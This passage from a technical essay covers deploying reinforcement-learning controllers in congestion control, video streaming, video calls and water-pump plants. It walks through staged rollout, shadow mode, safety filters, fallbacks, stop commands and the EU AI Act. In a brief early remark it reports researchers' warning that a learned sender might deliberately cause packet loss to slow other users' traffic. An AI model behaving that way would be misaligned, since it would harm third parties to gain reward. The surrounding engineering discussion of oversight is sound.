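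Aurora's training simulator is a few hundred lines of Python with a single sender. It draws each link's properties at random: 100–500 packets a second, a delay of 50–500 milliseconds, a queue of 2–2,981 packets and up to 5% random loss. Jay and colleagues tested Aurora in an emulator, which sends real packets through Linux software over virtual links. Aurora had trained on links of about 1–6 megabits per second but kept links of up to 128 megabits per second almost full. It did badly when the delay was 1 millisecond, because processing packets in the emulator adds about 1 millisecond of noise that the simulator lacks. That noise doubles a 1-millisecond delay but changes a 50-millisecond delay by only 2%.

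Aurora also trained with no other traffic on the link. Jay and colleagues warn that a policy trained alongside older methods might learn to cause packet loss so that they slow down and free capacity. In a simulated data centre, *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021) found that two Aurora senders sharing a link never settled into a stable balance. Work on making Aurora share fairly continues in *Fair-Aurora* (2026), which compares ways to do so. So even on the internet, trials aren't fully independent, and a sender that experiments can slow down other people's traffic.

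### A network that keeps moving

RL software written for games pauses the game while the policy computes its next action. In *MVFST-RL*, Sivakumar, Delalleau and colleagues (2019) measured how such pauses affect a network sender that makes a decision every 100 milliseconds. Pausing for 25 milliseconds at each decision reduced the data sent in a minute by 1.1%, and pausing for 50 milliseconds reduced it by 11.4%. Their system keeps sending at the old setting until the new one is ready.

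This changes the information the policy needs. Suppose a link carries 1 packet per millisecond, 20 packets are waiting in the queue, and the policy takes 30 milliseconds to choose a new rate of 1 packet per millisecond. That rate keeps the queue steady only after it takes effect.

| Previous rate (packets per millisecond) | Change in the queue during the 30 milliseconds | Queue at the next decision |
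|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 × (2 − 1) = +30 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 30 × (0.5 − 1) = −15 | 5 |

The queue and the new action are the same in both rows, yet the results differ tenfold. A policy that receives only the queue length can't predict which will follow. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore add past actions to the state:

state = (network readings, last action, the action before that, …)

Their policy actually needed only about 3 milliseconds, which would give queues of 23 and 18.5 in the example.

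Computing time hardly matters for a pump controller that acts once a minute, but slow equipment and slow chemistry cause similar delays. At Drayton Valley, the organic matter reading took 30 minutes to start responding to a new coagulant dose. With a decision every three minutes, the policy would need at least its last ten doses as input to account for those that had not yet affected the reading.

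Sivakumar and colleagues trained their policy on six emulated routes and tested it only in emulators. It did poorly on a seventh route, which had a shorter delay and a queue that held only one packet. They suggest training on randomly varied networks, as Aurora's developers did.

### Video buffers and the Puffer trial

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks a few seconds long and stores each chunk at several quality levels. An adaptive bitrate algorithm picks the quality of the next chunk. The player keeps downloaded chunks in a buffer, which works much like a water tank. Downloads fill the buffer, playback drains it, and the picture freezes when it is empty.

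On a connection of 4 megabits per second, a 2-second chunk of video encoded at 5.5 megabits per second takes 2.75 seconds to arrive, so the buffer shrinks by 0.75 seconds. A chunk encoded at 2 megabits per second arrives in 1 second and adds 1 second to the buffer. Choosing the encoding rate is difficult because the connection's speed over the next few seconds is unknown.

In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) tested five algorithms on real viewers. They run Puffer, a free website that streams live television, and randomly assign each visit to an algorithm without telling the viewer which one. In about a year, Puffer streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 users. The main comparison covers 637,189 streams.

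| Algorithm | How it works | Time frozen (%) | Picture quality (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | MPC with a predictor trained on Puffer's data | 0.13 | 16.64 |
| MPC-HM | MPC with an average of recent speeds | 0.22 | 16.61 |
| BBA | Fixed rule based on the buffer level | 0.19 | 16.56 |
| Pensieve | RL policy trained in a simulator | 0.17 | 16.26 |
| RobustMPC-HM | More cautious MPC | 0.12 | 16.01 |

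Pensieve had beaten the simple buffer rule in earlier tests, but on Puffer its picture quality was lower, and although its video froze slightly less, the difference was within the margin of error. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Pensieve because it was designed for a high bitrate, while the others were given the picture quality of every available chunk.

Fugu's neural network only predicts how long a chunk of a given size will take to arrive, and MPC makes the decision. The actual time is known within seconds, so the network can learn from ordinary records without RL or random exploration. Puffer's records are probably also more varied than those of most plants, because several algorithms produced them.

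In an earlier version of the paper, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) isolated the effect of the training data by training a second copy of Fugu in an emulator. With real viewers, this copy did far worse than every other algorithm. The researchers also found no measurable difference between a predictor trained in February and one retrained every day until August. At Drayton Valley, by contrast, a frozen predictor went out of date within about a week.

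### Why replaying records misleads

Retraining Pensieve on connection speeds recorded by Puffer didn't help noticeably, although those speeds came from the right viewers. One likely reason is that a recorded speed depends on the chunk that somebody chose to send. Suppose every download has a fixed delay of 0.25 seconds before data flow at 4 megabits per second:

- recorded chunk of 1 megabit: 0.25 + 1/4 = 0.5 seconds, or an apparent 2 megabits per second
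- 8-megabit chunk in a simulator that replays this speed: 8/2 = 4 seconds
- 8-megabit chunk in reality: 0.25 + 8/4 = 2.25 seconds

A policy trained in that simulator would learn to avoid high quality for no good reason. *CausalSim* (Alomar, 2022) corrects for this by using data from a randomised trial to separate the state of the network from the effect of the algorithm. It cut errors by 53% and 61% on average compared with two other kinds of simulator. Simulators of water networks that replay recorded demand have a similar bias, because customers use more water and pipes leak more at higher pressure. A utility that occasionally varied its pumping schedule at random, within safe limits, would have the data to correct this bias.

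Simulator training can still work. Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plume*, a different team from the one at Autodesk, trained an RL policy called Gelato on 40,000 records from Puffer. Fewer than 6.5% of Puffer's connections were too slow for the highest quality, so a policy trained on random records mostly practises easy cases. The researchers grouped similar records and gave each group a weight of

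1 / (its share of all records)

which makes every group equally common in training. Over a year on Puffer, Gelato's viewers had 78% less freezing than Fugu's and 81% less than those with the buffer rule, with slightly better pictures. Differences that large can't be put down to chance.

Video froze 45% less with a version of Gelato trained without the weights than with an algorithm tuned with CausalSim, and 75% less with the weighted version. Adding the weights therefore cut freezing by more than half, from 55% to 25% of that algorithm's level. The rest of the improvement came from other changes, such as rewarding picture quality instead of bitrate. The 2020 result therefore applies to Pensieve and its training, not to simulators in general. But there were 2,400 slow connections to give extra weight to (6% of 40,000 records), whereas a utility may have only one power cut a year.

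### Learned controllers in commercial services

Facebook tested an RL policy on its own website. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, trained it in a simulator that replayed more than 100,000 viewing sessions. They then replaced the neural network with a formula that engineers could check:

target bitrate = a × predicted speed + b × buffer level + c

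In simulation, this simplification increased freezing by 0.8% on average and by 8.9% at the 95th percentile. In a week-long live test with over 30 million sessions, the formula raised the average bitrate by 1.6% and cut freezing by 0.4%. Yan and colleagues consider the change in freezing to be within statistical noise. On slow connections, bitrate rose by 5.9% and freezing fell by 2.4%. Mao and colleagues concede that for a formula this simple, tuning the constants directly is currently more practical than RL.

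Their method for setting the reward would suit water utilities. There was no agreed way to weigh video quality against freezing, so they searched for reward weights that gave the best quality while keeping freezing within a set limit relative to the existing algorithm. A utility could similarly minimise electricity cost while keeping water age close to its current level.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) did let their policy learn on real users. In *OnRL*, they ran it for a month on Taobao Live, a Chinese live-video service, with 151 test users. When packet delays start to rise, an older rule-based controller takes over, and the policy loses reward for causing the switch. This penalty discourages the policy from relying on its backup, a risk that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had warned about. Video freezing fell by 14%, though the sample was small, at 543 hours of video.

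Zhang and colleagues had good reason to train their learner during live use, because video froze 51% and 65% more often on a laboratory network than in the simulator under two simulator-trained policies. But without the backup, their learner exceeded the available capacity eight times in ten minutes. They call learning through such failures unacceptable for live video, even though the only harm is a frozen picture.

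Microsoft instead trained a policy for Teams calls on logs of about a million calls made under a rule-based controller (Khairy, Mittag and colleagues, *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation*, 2025). Every 60 milliseconds, the policy estimates how much data the connection can carry. The method extends implicit Q-learning (IQL), and the reward comes from models that predict how people would rate the sound and picture. The researchers consider exploration on real calls unsafe because it can spoil the calls. They chose the final version by testing on a laboratory network, which few utilities have.

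In a two-week randomised trial with over 25 million calls, users marked 1.6% of rated calls as poor, down from 1.8%, a relative drop of 11%. The reported p-value of 0.022 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 21% for that drop. The predicted picture score rose by 0.05%, and sound quality hardly changed. The policy now runs in Teams, which makes it one of the clearest cases of offline RL improving a live service. *Mowgli* (2024) describes a similar controller for video calls, also trained entirely on existing logs.

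Gains elsewhere are often tiny. *Towards User-level QoE* (2025) reports a ten-day trial of software that adapts a video algorithm's goals to each viewer. Freezing fell by 1.3% and bitrate rose by 0.1%, changes that only a service with tens of millions of daily users could detect. In *ReForge* (2026), a language model rewrites the rules for choosing between existing algorithms whenever a new network appears. The software adopts a rewrite only if it does not worsen simulated performance on any earlier network. In a real browser on artificially slowed connections, the system had 0.7 seconds of freezing per session, compared with 1.9 for RobustMPC, but it has no reported trial on public users.

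### Randomised trials with one set of pumps

A five-minute Teams call contains 5,000 decisions, and a pump controller acting once a minute would take three and a half days to make as many. Microsoft can also try a new policy on a small share of calls and withdraw it. A water utility cannot do this because a town's customers all depend on the same pumps.

A utility can still randomise by day, much as the cooling plants alternated between controllers. Suppose that, after adjusting for weather and demand, the daily electricity cost varies by 10% around its average and the days are independent. With 50 days under each controller, the standard error of the difference is

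10% × √(2/50) = 2%

which is enough to detect a saving of 4%. Real days are less independent, because one controller inherits the tank level that the other left behind, so the utility would need longer blocks or more days.

Rare failures are much harder to compare. Only 4% of Puffer's streams froze, and even a year of viewing per algorithm wasn't enough to reliably detect a 20% difference in freezing. If a water network's controller caused one serious loss of pressure a year on average, a 50-day trial would have an 87% chance of recording none.

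## From a trained policy to a live plant

A town can't test a new pump policy on just 1% of its water, so developers have to hand over control in stages. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a plan for the liquid cooling of supercomputers. The policy runs first in a simulator, then on a small physical test rig, and then in shadow mode, where it receives live data but nobody carries out its decisions. It then controls a non-critical part of the plant under supervision before it controls anything more. For pumps, it makes sense to test the policy on old logs before the simulator stage and to have it advise operators for a period after shadow mode.

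An imaginary policy sets the flow of a pumping station once an hour. The station can pump up to 1,000 cubic metres an hour into a tank that is 10 metres deep and covers 1,600 square metres. Operators keep at least 3 metres of water in reserve.

### Old logs and injected faults

The easiest test uses a year of logs that the developers kept out of training. The year has to be continuous because the tank level hardly changes from one minute to the next. If the developers held out random minutes instead, the training data would contain a near-copy of every test row.

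This test catches mistakes such as wrong units, a clock an hour out after the change to summer time, or wild decisions when a reading is missing. It also shows how often the policy disagrees with the operators. If the policy and operators agree on 90% of decisions, all of the policy's savings and new risks come from the other 10%, and the logs don't record what the policy's choices would have led to in those cases.

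A simulator can estimate that, and it also lets engineers break things on purpose. Suppose they freeze the simulated level sensor at 6 metres while the pumps are off and customers draw 800 cubic metres an hour. The tank drops to its reserve in six hours, but the policy still receives a reading of 6 metres. The remedy is to compare the sensor with the flow meters:

expected change in one hour = (0 − 800) / 1,600 = −0.5 metres

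If the reading hasn't moved after an hour, the software should stop trusting it.

A policy that handles 1,000 independent simulated faults without a failure probably fails in fewer than about 0.3% of such cases (the 95% upper confidence limit). But that limit applies only to the kinds of fault that someone thought to simulate, and EPANET does not model surges.

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes the simulator a permanent part of the controller. In its design for data-centre cooling, one loop uses the plant's sensors to keep a simulator, or "digital twin", up to date, and the other uses the twin to train and test a collection of policies. At each decision, several policies propose actions and the twin simulates each one. The software moves unsafe actions to the nearest safe ones and picks the best action. An expert can then approve the choice, change it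 or switch to a more cautious policy.

In the twin, the best policy used 4.09% less energy than standard industry rules. The abstract describes a validation on a real data centre's cooling system, but Zhang and colleagues report no live trial. The twin's average error for the power of the whole cooling plant was 1.86%, almost half the saving. Some of that error would cancel out if the twin's energy estimates for both controllers were wrong in the same way. A more basic weakness is that the researchers use the same twin to train the policies, rank them and check their actions, so a single mistake in it can go undetected in all three steps.

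LC-Opt's results also come from simulation. Its best policy kept groups of servers within their temperature range 95.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for fixed rules, and cut the cooling towers' power use by 13%. On one larger system that it hadn't trained on, the policy still controlled temperatures better than the rules but used 2% more tower power. Naug and colleagues had only planned the physical rig when they published. A rig would add real delays, noise and communication faults, as the small network in Aalborg did for Ledesma's pressure controller, though it can't reproduce a whole town.

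### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the policy receives the same live readings as the operators, and the software records the actions the policy would have taken. This shows whether the policy works on raw data, which caused trouble in the live test on the DIII-D tokamak. It also shows whether decisions arrive on time and how often a safety check would have blocked one. Because the policy can't affect the plant, a utility can run it this way through a whole summer and winter.

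Shadow mode never shows the result of an action that nobody took, and it can also misrepresent how the policy would behave. Suppose the policy fills the tank to 6 metres once each night, while the operators leave the pumps off until 6 a.m. The level rises by 0.5 metres an hour at full flow and falls by about 0.1 metres an hour with the pumps off.

| Time | Level with the policy in control (m) | Decision | Real level in shadow mode (m) | Decision |
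|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | 5.0 | Pump | 5.0 | Pump |
| 3:00 | 5.5 | Pump | 4.9 | Pump |
| 4:00 | 6.0 | Off | 4.8 | Pump |
| 5:00 | 5.9 | Off | 4.6 | Pump |

The shadow record contains four hours of pumping, although the policy would have pumped for only two if it had controlled the pumps. Each decision responds to a tank that the operators are controlling, so adding up the decisions doesn't show how much electricity the policy would use. Developers can apply the decisions to a simulated tank instead, but that only gives them another simulation result.

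### Advice to operators

When operators start to receive the policy's recommendations, they carry out some of its previously untried actions. Google's first cooling system and the boiler software DeepThermal both made recommendations to operators.

The results make the policy look better than it is, because operators choose which recommendations to follow. Suppose they accept 70 out of 100 and nothing goes wrong. They probably refused the ones that looked risky, and a policy in control would have carried those out too. The utility should therefore record every refusal and the reason for it. A reason such as "football match tonight" also adds information missing from the logs. A rising acceptance rate doesn't prove that the recommendations are good, because operators may stop checking them after 500 good ones.

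The opposite problem is distrust. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which the share of data-centre respondents who trusted AI decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. Explanations might help, but good ones are hard to produce. Naug and colleagues converted their cooling-tower policy into a decision tree, a chain of simple comparisons that a person can in principle follow, but the tree had 1,695 nodes. It also lost most of the policy's gain over the fixed rules, with an average reward of 370, compared with 397 for the original policy and about 360 for the rules. They also had language models explain the policy's actions. An expert who reviewed one explanation found that it explained the temperature setpoint but not how the policy had divided the coolant.

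### Hard limits and the nearest safe action

Before a policy can send commands by itself, the plant needs protection that works even when the policy is wrong. Google's data centres and BCOOLER had several layers of this protection.

The innermost layer belongs in the programmable logic controller (PLC), the small industrial computer at the station that switches the pumps. Its rules might start a pump when a float switch detects that the tank is below 3 metres, block a restart within 15 minutes of the last one, and limit how fast valves move. The PLC applies these rules many times a second, even if the link to the control room is down, and the policy must not have permission to change them. Engineers must also decide which rule takes priority when two conflict, such as when the tank reaches 3 metres five minutes after a pump stopped.

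Between the policy and the PLC sits a safety layer, or filter. In DCVerse it replaces an unsafe action a with the closest safe one:

safe action = the a′ in the safe set with the smallest distance ‖a′ − a‖

For a single flow, this means raising or lowering it to the nearest permitted value. Suppose the tank is at 3.4 metres, the policy outputs a flow of 200 cubic metres an hour, and demand in the next hour could reach 1,100.

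- level after an hour: 3.4 + (200 − 1,100) / 1,600 ≈ 2.84 metres
- lowest safe flow: 1,100 − 1,600 × (3.4 − 3.0) = 460

The filter sends a flow of 460. It should plan for the top of the forecast range, a demand of 1,100, rather than the most likely value, 900. Planning for 900 would allow a flow of 260, and the tank would then fall below 3 metres if demand reached 1,100.

Checking one hour ahead isn't enough. Suppose customers draw 1,300 cubic metres an hour during a three-hour evening peak. Even at full flow the tank loses

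3 × (1,300 − 1,000) / 1,600 ≈ 0.56 metres

so it has to start the peak with at least 3.56 metres. If it starts with 3.2, the first hour still passes the filter's check, but in the second hour no flow is safe. The filter therefore needs a higher limit before the peak.

A filter can also hide a bad policy. If it changes the action every hour, the filter is controlling the plant instead of the policy, so the number of corrections is worth tracking. If the level sensor reads half a metre too high, the filter will let the water drop half a metre below the tank's minimum level, so the PLC should have a separate float switch.

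### Convex correction

*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* describes a method that adjusts every action, including those that break no limit. A neural network learns from logs to predict a cost, which in the study's simulated polymer reactor is the distance of the temperature and the polymer concentration from their targets. The network's design makes the predicted cost convex in the action. In other words, the cost curve is shaped like a bowl, with no false low points where a search could get stuck. The software then moves the action downhill:

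corrected action = a − η × slope of the predicted cost at a

Suppose the policy proposes a = 2, the predicted cost is (a − 6)², and η is 0.25. The slope at 2 is −8, so the corrected action is 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 4. A variant that also uses the curvature would reach 6 in one step.

The bowl shape makes the network less accurate. In one test the convex network's average error was 2.20, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary network. A low predicted cost doesn't guarantee that the plant stays within a limit, so this method can't replace the filter. In the simulated reactor, offline policies with the correction could outperform conventional control. Like LC-Opt and DCVerse, the method has not been reported to run on real equipment.

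### Fallback and stop

The old controller has to be ready to take over at any time. A common arrangement is a heartbeat, a counter that the policy's computer increases every minute. If the counter stops for three minutes, the PLC goes back to the old tank-level rules.

A rule that starts a pump below one level and stops it above another has no instruction for the levels in between, so when the old rules take over from the policy, they must start from the pump's current state. The tank may also be too low for the old rules to recover. If the policy has let the level drop to 3.2 metres before the evening peak, it can still fall into the reserve with the old rules running the station at full flow. The filter should therefore keep the tank at levels from which the old controller can recover, even if the policy could manage with less water.

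Stopping the policy is harder than it sounds, because some of its commands may still be waiting. Suppose that at 14:00 it schedules a flow of 200 for 15:00 and a flow of 1,000 for 17:00, and an operator presses stop at 14:30. If this only shuts down the policy's software, the 15:00 command will still run. Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, a column from November 2026, makes this point in its title. A complete stop could work like this:

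1. The control system withdraws the policy's permission to send commands.
2. It deletes the policy's waiting commands from every queue, including the one in the PLC.
3. The PLC rejects late arrivals. Each command carries a session number and an expiry time, and the stop ends the session.
4. The old rules or the operator take over, and the screen lists the cancelled commands.

The operator needs that list because cancelling the 17:00 command could leave the tank low for the peak. Movements that have already begun are an exception, because suddenly reversing a half-closed valve could cause a surge. The PLC should instead bring the valve to a safe position at normal speed.

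### Limited and wider authority

With these protections in place, the utility can give the policy limited control, for example over a district with a second source of supply, only at night, or within 10% of the usual flow. The data centre in China handed over four cooling units per room before it handed over all of them. The hybrid scheme that Patel and colleagues tested in simulation uses the policy for only part of the day and follows past schedules for the rest.

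At this stage, the utility can measure for the first time what the policy does when nobody selects its actions. It can count pump starts, read the electricity meter and put fast pressure loggers in the pipes. But partial control can distort the result. If two stations feed the same tank and the policy runs one of them, operators at the other will make up any shortfall. Their extra pumping may offset the saving at the first station, so the utility has to measure both. A trial limited to changes of up to 10% also can't show the effect of 30% changes.

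The utility should decide in advance what would lead it to expand or reduce the policy's authority. Otherwise people will argue about the criteria after an incident, when some of them have a stake in the answer.

Giving the policy wider authority exposes it to more seasons and more interactions between stations, but engineers learn little about rare disasters this way. If serious failures occur at random, a year without one shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three a year. To show that it is below one in ten years, the utility would need 30 years without a failure. For such events, engineers have to rely on the limits, the filter and the fallback, which they can test deliberately, for example by cutting the policy's connection on a quiet afternoon. Operators should also run the pumps by hand occasionally, to stay in practice and keep the logs varied.

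### EU law and agency guidance in December 2026

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These components count as high-risk because a failure could put life and health at risk on a large scale, according to the text reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 55*. The duties include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, with a way to stop the system.

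They don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, this year's amendments set a start date of 2 December 2027 for the list of uses that includes water and energy supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. One reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared.

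It's unclear whether a pump policy is a safety component. Recital 55 defines safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. Software that schedules pumps to save electricity might not meet that definition, but a learned safety filter for the same pumps probably would.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* treats an AI water-pressure sensor as a safety component, but not software that forecasts electricity demand or warns grid operators of a possible outage. None of its examples concerns pump control, so they don't settle whether a pump controller is a safety component. Perhaps the closest is AI that adjusts traffic lights, which the Commission considers to have a direct impact on safety, and a policy that can cut off a district's water pressure looks similar.

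Keeping a person in charge may not take the policy out of scope either. Cuatrecasas, a law firm, reports that under the draft guidelines a system's status depends on its intended purpose, and human involvement doesn't rule out high-risk status. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes a second test, under which a system counts as high-risk if its failure would endanger health, safety or property. That would probably cover pump control, but the test may apply only to regulated products. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

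In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as PLCs and SCADA systems. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it for the task, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and failsafes.

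Security is also a reason to move slowly through the stages. In shadow mode, data only has to flow out of the control network, so a one-way link is enough. A policy that controls the plant needs a path to send commands back in, which an attacker could also use.

### When the policy keeps learning

If the policy continues to learn on the plant, as RLCore says its RLTune software does, the plant may eventually be controlled by a version that nobody has tested. The new training data will also come mostly from the policy's own decisions, so it may contain less and less information about the effects of other actions.

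Freezing the policy avoids this, but a frozen policy can go out of date, as the frozen predictor at Drayton Valley did. A compromise is to keep a frozen version in control while a copy learns from the same data. Every month or so, the copy is tested on the held-out logs, on the simulated faults and for a period in shadow mode, and it replaces the frozen version if it passes. Engineers could also let the software adjust a few numbers, such as the pumps' efficiency, within ranges they have approved, while the filter and the PLC limits stay fixed.

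A controller's behavior can change even when its policy is frozen, if another part of the controller keeps changing. In DCVerse, the twin helps to choose each action, and new sensor data keep adjusting the twin. If a flow meter drifts, the twin may start to accept actions it used to reject. Updates to the twin therefore need the same tests as updates to a policy.

Under the AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. If the system keeps learning, Article 43 provides that changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. A supplier of pump software could therefore specify from the start what may change, within what limits and after which tests.
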